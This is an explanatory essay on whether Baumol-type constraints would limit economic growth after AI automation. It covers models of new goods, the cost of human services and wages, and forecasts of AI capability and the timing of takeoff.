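Overall growth can also stay constant even if productivity growth eventually speeds up for every good. Trammell describes an endless series of goods. Productivity in making each good rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite and the good is free, but each good reaches that point a little later than the one before it.

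He compares these goods to books. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free. If people read only old books, the output of the books they read would already have exploded. Instead, they spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

Let i be the time left until a good becomes free, measured so that people first buy the good when i = 1. In the model, the good's share of spending is −4·i·ln(i), and its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i·ln(i)). The good's contribution to total growth is the product of the two:

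(−4·i·ln(i)) × (−1/(i·ln(i))) = 4

The time left cancels out, so goods at every stage contribute equally, and total growth is always 400% per unit of time. The unit is the time from a good's first sale until it becomes free. If that takes a century, real GDP grows 4% a year, and individual goods develop as follows.

| Years until the good is free | Its share of spending, compared with the highest share it ever has | Growth in its quantity, per year |
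|---|---|---|
| 90 | 26% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 94% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 63% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 13% | 21.7% |

People spend the most on a good while its quantity is growing slowly. By the time that growth speeds up, they have nearly all they want of the good and spend most of their money on newer ones.

Trammell told Epoch AI that many real products follow a similar path. A new product starts with a tiny share of spending because it is expensive. As it gets cheaper, people at first buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total, but once they have plenty, further price cuts reduce their spending. Food is late in this process. He cites work by the economist James Bessen that documents such a rise and fall for several important products, but he has not measured the effect across the whole economy.

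He tentatively guesses that this pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) develops a related idea, showing that if a constant number of new goods appears each year, measured GDP can keep growing at a positive rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume.

The book model shows that total growth need not accelerate even if the output of every good does, but it does not imply that growth would stay at 4% after full automation. If robots did everything ten times as fast, including inventing new goods, a good might go from first sale to free in ten years instead of a hundred, and the same formula would give growth of 40% a year. Growth would stay at its old pace only if something kept this process as slow as before. For real books, the main limit is the time it takes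 to write a new one, which AI can shorten.

### Riedel's objections

In a comment below Trammell's 2025 essay, the physicist Jess Riedel objected that the two-good example is just the ordinary Baumol effect and has little to do with automation or invention. Riedel kept the same formula for satisfaction but made both goods available from the start. Productivity grows at a constant rate r₁ in good 1 and at a lower rate r₂ in good 2. At first people buy only good 1. Once they have enough of it, they start to buy good 2 as well, and from then on total growth is

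g = r₂ + (r₁ − r₂)·e^(−r₂·t)

where t is the time since they started. If r₁ is 30% and r₂ is 10%, growth falls from 30% to 17% after ten years and to 11% after thirty. Nobody has invented anything, and productivity growth in each good has stayed the same. The slowdown comes from the assumption that people tire of good 1 but never of good 2.

Riedel concluded from this that, to predict growth after full automation, it would be more useful to study what people want than to guess which products AI will introduce. Riedel also concluded that nothing about AI makes it more likely than earlier technologies to make people turn to slow goods, so the past should be a fair guide. Riedel expects rapid growth as long as some people pursue projects without a natural limit, such as exploring another galaxy.

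Trammell agreed that the mechanism is basically Baumol's and said he had designed the example to make that easy to see. His point was that the mechanism doesn't require a task that only humans can do. People who raise the Baumol objection to AI usually have such a task in mind, and the usual response is that no such task is important enough. That response fails if a product made entirely by machines can slow growth in the same way.

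He disagreed that the past is a good guide. If AI only sped up the existing economy, it would be a coincidence for people to turn to slow goods at the same time. But the advances that automate production may also make the new goods possible, and then the two would arrive together. Growth of 30% a year would also soon make the economy hundreds of times larger, so people's tastes could change at levels of wealth nobody has experienced.

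Riedel answered that almost anything could be made in small amounts without full automation, given enough time, and could think of only contrived exceptions. Riedel also suspected that growth would slow only if goods differed dramatically, either in how quickly people tire of them or in how productivity in making them grows. Trammell replied with a version of the model in which every good eventually becomes free. In this version, people tire of every good equally quickly, and every good follows the same path at a different time.

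That model is an answer to Riedel's second point, but the historical record does not clearly support either one. Over the past two centuries, many products became far cheaper, people moved on to others, and US growth stayed near 2% a year, as one would expect if new goods restrain growth. But human labor was scarce throughout that time, so weak links in production could explain the steady growth just as well. Full automation would remove the scarcity of human labor, but new goods could still restrain growth.

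By the end, the disagreement was mostly about how likely the effect is. Trammell added new goods to the title of his essay to make clear that automation alone does not produce the result. He also wrote that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed automation's boost to growth, and that they would add to that boost if their output grew faster than average.

### Why the order of inventions matters

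Economists who model long-run growth usually assume that everyone has the same homothetic preferences, so that rich and poor divide their spending in the same proportions. Trammell thinks this assumption is why they have mostly overlooked the effect of new goods. Under it, real GDP growth equals the growth of a measure of satisfaction that depends only on what people consume now, so the order in which goods became plentiful doesn't matter.

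Actual preferences are not like this. A starving person spends nearly all of their money on food, while a billionaire spends almost none of theirs on it. Two economies can therefore start and end with the same goods, yet differ in how much their real GDP has grown. In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines a United States that is identical to the real one in 1950 and in 2025, but where the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He says that rearranging the events in between could make real GDP growth over the whole period any number at all.

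Differences in taste between people are enough to cause this. Suppose half the population spends all its money on films and the other half spends all its money on wine. The two groups start and end with equal incomes, and the output of each good doubles over the period. In one history, film output doubles while film lovers temporarily have 80% of all income, and wine output doubles while wine lovers have 80%. Each good has a weight of 80% in GDP growth while its output is growing, so real GDP rises by a factor of 2^0.8 × 2^0.8, or about 3.0. In another history, each good doubles while the people who like it have only 20% of income, so real GDP rises by a factor of 2^0.2 × 2^0.2, or about 1.3. In both histories, everyone ends up with twice as much as at the start.

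The string quartets have a similar effect. Suppose growth averages 5% a year for fifty years in an economy without quartets and 2% in one with them. If the quartets then disappear, both economies are left with the same amount of food and nothing else. Yet real GDP has risen about 11.5-fold in the first and at most 2.7-fold in the second.

Baqaee and Burstein (2021) show in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Demand Instability* that the problem also arises in ordinary statistics. During the Covid pandemic, people's tastes changed abruptly, for example away from services that involve close contact. They calculate that even after every price and quantity had returned to its starting level, measured real GDP could be as much as 6% higher or lower than before if the recovery did not exactly reverse the steps of the collapse.

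Such errors can also make growth look too high, unlike in Trammell's examples, where slow measured growth hides large gains. US total factor productivity rose 60% between 1948 and 2014, and Baqaee and Burstein calculate that it would have risen 78% if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1948. The difference is the usual measure of the Baumol effect. But if the mix changed only because people's demands changed as they grew richer or older, productivity valued according to their present demands rose only 47%. Today's consumers care more than earlier ones did about services whose productivity has grown slowly, so that slow growth matters more to them than the official figures reflect.

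### Things that robots cannot make more of

Some things would remain scarce however many robots there were. Trammell lists several that might hold down GDP growth permanently:

- natural resources used in production
- natural places that people enjoy directly, such as beaches
- historical objects
- fast routes for people and their property, such as reserved road lanes and cleared flight paths
- some parts of governance
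- the human touch

Thompson and colleagues raise the related problem of positional goods, which people value because they rank above what others have. Even if robots built everyone a mansion, only one family could have the largest house in town.

Like human-only services, such things limit growth only if people do not readily accept alternatives. People who cannot afford a natural beach might be content with an artificial one, but a museum that wants a Vermeer will not accept a copy. Trammell himself argues that inventors usually find substitutes for products in limited supply, which is a reason to doubt that many of these limits would be permanent.

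Still, he sees a chance of roughly one in three that something in fixed supply permanently keeps GDP growth from exceeding about ten times its current rate, the usual threshold for explosive growth. If no such limit applies, he sees a further one-in-four chance that growth peaks below that level anyway. The total is

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

so he gives even odds that growth will at some point exceed ten times today's rate.

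Trammell's one-in-three estimate covers the human touch, which is the ordinary Baumol constraint on human-only services, as well as limits that would remain after full automation. By his reckoning, the chance that growth stays limited even if people accept machines for everything must therefore be lower, though he does not say by how much.

His estimates for the other cases are very wide. If everything is automated and nothing in fixed supply limits growth, he thinks it natural to expect growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's, based on how quickly robots could copy themselves. But his middle range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times the current rate. He notes that 25 years of growth at 30% would make real GDP roughly a thousand times larger, a bigger change than from bare subsistence to a middle-class life today. Nobody knows whether people that rich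 would want more of the same goods or different ones.

Trammell still thinks much faster growth is likely. Robots could multiply quickly and speed up invention, and he finds most of the proposed limits unconvincing. If robots could do every job better than people, he expects that some country would eventually let them, regardless of other countries' licensing rules. He told Epoch AI that military competition might also push countries to keep growing even if they would rather slow down. New goods might keep measured growth moderate for a while, even as the world changed dramatically, but he would find it strange if they kept it as low as it is now indefinitely.

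### A limit on GDP and a limit on what people can have

Some of these limits would hold down measured growth without reducing what people can have. Suppose half of all spending goes to renting natural beaches and the output of everything else grows 30% a year, so real GDP grows 15%. If a government banned beach rentals, beaches would drop out of the average and growth would jump to 30%, even though people would have lost the beaches and gained nothing. Trammell notes that banning human labor would have the same effect in an economy held back by demand for the human touch.

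A ban would not help if the limit came from ores or energy, because factories would still need them, and their scarcity would reduce the output of everything that depends on them. Trammell puts some aspects of governance in the same category. For example, if every new power plant had to wait for a decision that only a human legislature could make, people would go without the electricity in the meantime.

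New goods don't restrict anyone in this way. In the two-good example, people have as much of good 1 as they want at its falling price, and they have good 2 as well. Whether that economy has explosive growth depends entirely on the definition. It does not under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which uses measured output. But measured output would mislead someone who wants to know whether AI will cure diseases or end poverty.

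Valuing all output at one fixed year's prices would not solve the problem. Trammell points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at today's prices would soar, although people would only have gained free orange juice. He suggests choosing a measure that suits the question. Energy use, for example, could measure how quickly humanity is consuming the universe's resources. He also allows that real GDP might be a reasonable measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

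For well-being, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose a measure based on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. At the current US government figure of $13.7 million, a typical person would pay $1,370 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. People will pay more if the life ahead of them is better, whatever makes it better, including products that did not exist before. They will also pay more if an extra dollar means less to them, so one has to correct for that. The correction uses interest rates, which reflect how quickly people expect the value of an extra dollar to fall:

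growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate

Here ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is set at 1% a year. The main estimate for the US from 1940 to 2024 is 6.0% + 1% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, which compounds to roughly a sevenfold rise over the period. In the later working paper, Trammell and Jones say lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold, compared with about a doubling by conventional methods. This would fit the idea that new goods have improved life more than consumption statistics suggest.

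The estimate is too fragile to settle the matter. If the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on short-term US government debt, the same method would imply that well-being had fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the main estimate implies that well-being fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, a period that brought the internet and much better treatments for heart disease and HIV.

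## How falling wages would change the cost of human services

One reply to the Baumol objection disputes that human services will keep getting more expensive. Most other replies accept this and look for ways to keep it from limiting growth. In Baumol's account, a barber's pay rises because more productive industries compete for the same workers. If machines take over those industries, their former workers may compete with the barber for work instead. That could lower wages and make haircuts, childcare and home care cheaper.

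This can happen only once machines make the goods, since the wage cancels out of the relative price when people make both.

### Who has argued this

Siegler reports Tracy Alloway's version of this argument, which comes from the April 2026 Odd Lots episode *Planet Money Turned Everyday Annoyances Into an Economics Book*. The episode also discussed the cost of daycare. Siegler expects doctors, lawyers and accountants to become cheaper as well, but that would mostly be because AI does their work. Daycare still needs people, so it gets cheaper only if more people are willing to do it for less.

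The same disagreement came up over *Why AC is cheap but AC repair is a luxury*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z. The essay gives Baumol's explanation, which relies on productive sectors creating well-paid jobs. A response on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, objects that AI may not create those jobs. Displaced workers would then move into work that machines can't do, making that work cheaper.

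Economists have found the same effect in formal models. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that with fixed amounts of capital and labor, wages first rise with automation and then fall, because past a certain point labor is no longer scarce, even though some tasks still need people. Kording and Marinescu find a similar pattern when AI takes over everything that people can do remotely, which pushes workers into physical and in-person jobs. At first, cheap AI raises wages by making the remaining workers more productive, but eventually so many workers crowd into these jobs that wages fall.

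Kording and Marinescu chose two of their simulation's parameters so that wages would rise and then fall. The simulation therefore shows that wages could fall, but not how likely that is. In another of their simulations, the stock of AI doubles every six months while automation is under way, and wages never fall.

### An economy of 100 workers

Suppose 80 of 100 workers make goods and 20 provide services. Each produces one unit an hour, so an hour of service costs one unit of goods, and people spend 80% of their money on goods and 20% on services. Machines then take over the production of goods, and all 100 workers move into services.

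If people keep dividing their spending in the same way, they spend a quarter as much on services as on goods. When machines make 160 units of goods an hour, twice the old output, people spend the equivalent of 40 units on services. That buys 100 hours of service at 0.4 units each, 60% below the old price of 1 unit. As machines make more goods, people spend more on services, but there are still only 100 hours to buy, so the price rises. It returns to 1 unit when machines make 400 units of goods an hour.

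This threshold of 400 is the same for any homothetic preferences. At the old price, people bought four units of goods for every hour of service, and under homothetic preferences they would choose the same proportions at that price however rich they became. With 100 hours of service available, they can do so only if there are 400 units of goods. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far the price moves on either side of the threshold. If σ is constant,

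price of an hour of service = (goods output ÷ 400)^(1/σ)

| Goods output | Price of a service hour at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 160 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

The price of human services falls furthest when σ is low, because people then have little use for extra services, even if they are cheap. A low σ also makes the price rise fastest once goods become plentiful.

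If goods output starts at 80, it passes 400 after about six years at 30% annual growth, compared with 54 years at 3%. Explosive growth would therefore soon end the period of cheap services. Their price would recover even sooner if richer people wanted proportionately more human services, as some evidence on income effects suggests.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* describes what may happen after the threshold. Workers continued to prosper even as machines took over most farm jobs and computing became almost free. But displaced farm workers could move to factories that were hiring, whereas the workers in the example have to wait until machine-made goods are plentiful enough to make their services valuable again.

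### Cheap services and scarce labor

Services barely slow growth in this economy while they are cheap. At σ = 0.5 and 160 units of goods, services account for 9% of spending. If goods output grows 30% a year and service hours stay fixed, total growth is about 27%. At 1,600 units of goods, services account for half of spending and total growth is 15%, but by then an hour of service costs 16 times as much as it did before automation.

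Human services can't stay cheap while a shortage of human labor limits output, because buyers would compete for that labor and push up its wage. If caregivers held back the growth of the whole economy, we should expect them to be very well paid. Low wages would be a sign that the Baumol constraint is not binding yet, but it could still bind later.

A lower price also doesn't raise real GDP by itself, because real GDP growth depends on quantities. If barbers charge 60% less, real GDP rises only if people get more haircuts. If the number of haircuts stays the same, customers gain what the barbers lose.

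In the example, service hours rise fivefold as workers move into services, the same increase as six years of growth at 30%. But this can happen only once. In the US, roughly three in ten workers already have jobs in education, care, hospitality and similar services. If all other workers joined them, their number would rise 3.3-fold, the same increase as less than five years of growth at that rate. After that, the quantity of these services could grow only if there were more people, people worked longer, or each worker could serve more customers.

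### Why workers might not have to accept less

The example assumes that workers cannot go back to making goods by hand. If they could, a service worker facing a price of 0.4 would do better to return, because an hour of that work still produces one unit of goods. People would leave services until the price rose back to 1. With machines making 160 units, 48 people would make goods by hand and 52 would provide services. There would be 208 units of goods, four for each hour of service, and nobody's wage would have fallen.

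Restrepo uses this reasoning to prove that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much. Some workers could still earn less than before, because the proof covers only total wages.

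The proof fails if the zone needs something that machines also use, such as land, energy or factory buildings, because the workers would have to outbid the machines for it. Bastani and colleagues show how much this can matter in the main scenario of their EU model:

| | Wages | Cost of public services |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can rent more capital at the old price | Rise 2.8% | Rises 1.5% |
| The amount of capital is fixed | Fall 9–10% | Falls |

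In the second case, the rental price of capital rises by roughly 8%. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and the equipment they would need for other work costs more. Bastani and colleagues suggest reading this case as the short run and the first case as the long run. On that reading, Alloway's argument applies to the first years of a wave of automation, while Baumol's applies once investment has caught up.

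*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that falling wages also weaken the incentive to automate, because firms save less by replacing a worker. When Bastani and colleagues double private-sector automation while keeping capital fixed, they find no solution in which machines remain cheaper than workers, so firms would not automate that much until more capital was available.

Some economists doubt that wages will fall. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, calculate the labor share of income that would maximize wages. They estimate that labor's actual share is above this level in the US and eleven other industrialized countries, so more automation should raise wages there. By their estimate, labor's falling share of income accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that AI would lower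 wages only if it could replace labor more easily than existing studies suggest.

This is a good reason to expect moderate automation to raise wages, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly everything, because the estimates are based on less capable machines. Autor and Kausik's result also reverses once labor's share falls below the level at which wages are highest.

### Restrepo's limit on wages

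Restrepo also finds an upper limit on wages. Once computers can do a job, nobody will pay a person more for it than the computing would cost:

wage ≤ A × α

α is the computing needed to replace a worker, and A is output per unit of computing. For someone who can do several kinds of work, α is for the kind that takes the most computing. People who work alongside machines at such a task earn exactly the wage limit. People in jobs that firms have left entirely to humans earn less, since firms would automate those jobs if wages were higher.

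The limit stays above zero because computing power used to replace a worker can't produce anything else. But the limit does not rise as the economy gains computing power.

The cost of replacing a worker with computing might be very high at first. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second, based on an estimate for 2023, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, all the world's computers could have replaced only 1,000 to 100,000 people, and computing would be far too valuable to use for cutting hair.

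In the economy of 100 workers, suppose a machine could provide an hour of service for three units of goods. As goods became plentiful, the price of the service would rise past its old level but stop at 3, and machines would provide any additional hours. The price could not reach the 16 shown in the table. But for a service that only humans can provide, α is infinite, so the price has no upper limit. If most people could provide such services, most wages would have no upper limit either.

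Wages could also fall suddenly. Suppose machines can do all but one of the essential tasks that electricians do. Electricians crowd into that last task, but their pay can still rise far above the cost of the computing needed to do their work, because nobody else can do it. When machines can do it too, this premium disappears at once. Restrepo expects such sudden falls if firms have plenty of computing power and are waiting only for better algorithms. If they lack computing power instead, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout.

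In other models, the limit affects workers differently. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay for workers whom AI can replace perfectly falls along with the price of AI, while workers needed both to build AI and to use it do better. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a person with the same abilities as an AI is worth the cost of one machine, but someone who is worse at the work and better at coordinating others can earn more.

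### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that wages could fall so low that people could not live on them. He starts from a standard formula for total output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Here A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital, and a and b measure how strongly output responds to labor and to capital. The wage is the output that one more worker adds. If AGI can do any job, running more copies of it has the same effect as adding workers. With a at two-thirds, a tenfold increase in L lowers the wage by 54% if nothing else changes. Wages might fall this way if AI systems multiplied much faster than factories, roads and railways.

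But capital would grow too, and AI could speed up technological progress. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years, even after companies widely deploy AGI. His long-run argument depends on inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land. If output also depends on land, a and b add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, a hundredfold increase in both labor and capital lowers wages by 37%, unless technology improves by 58% to make up for it.

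Barnett argues that technological progress must eventually slow, and that further growth in the number of AI systems would then push wages down. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below what people needed to survive, the population shrank and the scarcity of labor pushed wages back up. AI systems would not starve, so they could keep competing for work at any wage that covered their energy and hardware. They might also make it more profitable to use land for computers than for crops, which would leave less food for people.

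Comparative advantage would not prevent wages from falling too low to buy food, because it implies only that people gain from trading with machines, not how much they gain.

Barnett guesses, without calculating from a model, that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Technology may not reach its limits for thousands of years, so those limits give little support to the 20-year figure. That figure relies more on AI systems multiplying faster than other capital.

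Barnett and Restrepo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee on wages fails if land or energy is scarce, but he expects AGI to expand the supply of both. He adds that even then, the total income from labor, land and other scarce resources would rise. People who owned some of that land could be better off, while people who had only their labor to sell could be much worse off. Barnett stresses that he predicts low wages, not starvation, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity.

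### Who can take the remaining jobs

Services get cheaper only if displaced workers can move into them, and licensing can prevent that. Many US states require hairdressers to complete at least 1,000 hours of training, and becoming a nurse takes years. The LessWrong response also predicts that governments will reserve some jobs for people who sign off on AI's work, but says there will probably be too few of these jobs to matter.

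Licensing can make some services more expensive and others cheaper. Suppose that 10 of the original 20 service workers are licensed nurses and 10 are unlicensed cleaners, and that people always spend 10% of their money on each service. Machines take over goods production and make 160 units, and all 80 displaced workers become cleaners. The price of an hour of nursing doubles to two units of goods, while the price of an hour of cleaning falls by 78% to 0.22 units.

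A minimum wage limits the fall in price but leaves some people without work. In the original example with constant spending shares, suppose the minimum is 0.8 units of goods an hour. Services then get 20% cheaper instead of 60%, and people buy 50 hours instead of 100. The other 50 workers have no job. If the law sets the minimum in money, it also becomes stricter as machine-made goods get cheaper, because the same pay buys more of them. Childcare and home care already pay close to the minimum in many places, so their prices have little room to fall where such laws apply.

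A lack of skills is an obstacle even where no law applies. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?*, AI mostly affects office work, whereas earlier technologies affected a mix of office and manual work. A laid-off analyst may not be good at calming frightened patients or strong enough to lift them. Kording and Marinescu leave such difficulties out of their model, so its workers change jobs more easily than real workers would.

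AI could also reduce the skill needed to provide human services. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, find that automating the simplest parts of a job leaves work that requires more expertise and pays better, but when machines take over the hardest parts, more people can do what is left and pay tends to fall. For example, if AI made the difficult clinical decisions, people with a few months of training might be able to do much of a nurse's remaining work, licensing rules permitting.

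### Who can afford the services

A service can get cheaper relative to goods without getting cheaper for workers. If a parent and a childcare worker both earn 60% less, an hour of childcare still costs the parent an hour's pay. People whose income comes from owning machines gain the most.

In the economy of 100 workers, with constant spending shares and 160 units of goods, total income is worth 200 units of goods. Workers earn 40 of these and the owners of the machines get 160. If the workers own no machines, they can together buy 20 hours of service and 32 units of goods, and the owners buy the other 80 hours. Before automation, the workers could buy the same 20 hours of service but 80 units of goods. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, each person would have five times as much service and twice as many goods as before automation.

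Under homothetic preferences, ownership does not affect the price of services, but in reality it might. One reader of Imas's essay doubts that a small group of wealthy owners could want enough human services to employ everybody else, since they have limited time to use them. *The AI Layoff Trap* raises the broader problem that people's purchasing power collapses if wages fall close to the cost of AI, even if they keep their jobs.

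Sharing the income from machines would solve this problem, but it could also make services more expensive, because very cheap human services depend on many people having little other income. People with enough to live on might refuse to bathe strangers for 40% of the old wage. If half of the 100 workers stopped working, an hour of service would cost 0.8 units instead of 0.4.

### Wages in 2026

If the reversal had begun, displaced office workers would probably be moving into jobs such as home care, and pay in those jobs would probably be falling relative to the price of goods. The evidence from 2026 mostly covers the whole economy or office work, so it does not test this directly. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the US labor market so far as small and somewhat mixed, with some impact on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations.

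Others think the effects are already larger. Daniel Keum, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Quartz that AI is reducing demand for white-collar workers in the US, and that new jobs from new products could be years away. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on Wall Street research suggesting that companies had used AI as cover to raise prices while holding wages flat. Flat wages would fit Alloway's argument, but ordinary bargaining power could also explain them. Neither report shows that displaced workers have made care or haircuts cheaper.

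According to an analyst quoted in May by Fortune (2026), 2026 is the first year in 65 that the prices of technology goods have risen faster than wages. An hour of work therefore buys less technology than it did, as it would if wages were collapsing, but the main cause appears to be the AI boom's demand for hardware rather than workers competing for jobs. The situation is closer to the case in which Bastani and colleagues hold capital fixed and machines become more expensive. The price trend could reverse once chip factories catch up with demand.

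## How quickly the limit could be lifted

Many people who expect explosive growth accept that activities where productivity rises slowly are holding it back today, but they think the Baumol constraint only delays it. The length of the delay matters because a takeoff in 2035 would transform the lives of most people now working, but they would gain little from one in 2100.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

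Jones and Tonetti estimate how long the delay lasts by simulating the US economy from 2020 onward. They use the same production formula as in their study of past automation, with σ set to 0.3. Every year the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines and, much more slowly, people. Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, so in the long run research spending has to grow 3% for the stock of ideas to grow 1%.

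They run the simulation at two speeds. At the slower speed, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is their estimate of the gap in US private business since 1950. At the faster speed, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year.

| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
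|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| When growth explodes, if machines can eventually do every task | After about 2100 | Before 2060 |

At each speed, they also test three outcomes: 3% of tasks stay human forever, the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. If past patterns continue, GDP looks much the same in all three for about 75 years, so economists could not use it to tell during this century whether the constraint was permanent. Machines did 81% of tasks in 2023. If they take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, people will still do roughly 5% of tasks after 75 years, and the economy will not yet have reached the last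 3%.

At the faster speed, growth explodes unless some tasks always need people, but even then the wait is about 40 years. Jones and Tonetti give a simple approximation for the time until output becomes infinite:

t = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g)

Here Φ is the strength of the feedback from output to research and back, 2.06 in this case, and g is the initial growth rate of 4.2%. The approximation gives a wait of about 23 years, with growth passing 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, after about 20. In the full simulation, which tracks capital and ideas separately, the wait is almost twice as long.

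The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, which did not happen. If machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace in 2027, the same 40 years would end in the late 2060s.

### What AI progress implies for the simulations

The two simulations differ mainly in how quickly machines improve. On the tasks that AI already does, machines are improving far faster than in either simulation. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year.

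But the rate in the simulations is an average over everything machines do, including the work of trucks and furnaces, with each task weighted by its cost. Suppose that AI's efficiency triples each year while other machines improve 4% a year. AI would then have to account for about 6% of all spending on machines to raise the average to 10%, the rate in the faster simulation.

That share is modest but would be hard to maintain. At σ = 0.3, when the cost of a fixed set of tasks falls to a third, spending on them falls by more than half. So every year AI would have to more than double the range of tasks it does just to stay at 6%. The Baumol constraint applies among machines too, and the date of an explosion depends more on how quickly AI takes on new tasks than on how much cheaper it makes old ones.

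The simulations may also be too slow because they use a single process of automation for both production and research. If AI automates research long before it automates construction, ideas could accumulate faster than in either simulation, although firms would still need workers to put many of those ideas to use.

### Measurements of AI task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, it would grow from one hour to a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in a little under four years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model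 capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

However, the same proportional increase in the horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a reason to distrust the early part of the trend, but METR's newer tasks take people far longer than 30 minutes.

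A more serious problem is that a computer can check the answers to most of the tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Much of the work that now limits growth is like that, including management and teaching.

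*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their companies. By extrapolation, the best models in September should have completed 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times the estimate for Google.

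The comparison is rough because the extrapolation converts scores on a general index of AI capability into task lengths, and because some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even a 133-fold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at METR's pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's pace between June and October. If this continues, the delay will be much longer than two years.

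### Forecasts of AI that does its own research

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers with AI, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

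Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

They then use several methods to forecast when the AI researcher will arrive, and get dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend the same recent burst of progress. Outsiders also can't check that burst very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

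If the speed-up is real, it bears on the Baumol constraint, because AI research has weak links of its own, such as the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose that labor and computing each make up half the cost of research. At σ = 0.3, even unlimited labor would speed up research only about 1.35-fold (2^0.43), so a 1.7-fold speed-up would rule out a σ that low. At σ = 0.5, the limit would be 2-fold, which AI might already be approaching. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks the speed-up refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks in AI research, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

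Tadepalli (2026) asks in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* whether such a speed-up could sustain itself with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of researchers. AI would have to take over research tasks quickly enough and also do more work per chip on the tasks it had already taken over. Both are needed because the remaining human tasks would hold research back if AI only got more efficient, and the same chips would have to cover more and more work if it only took over more tasks.

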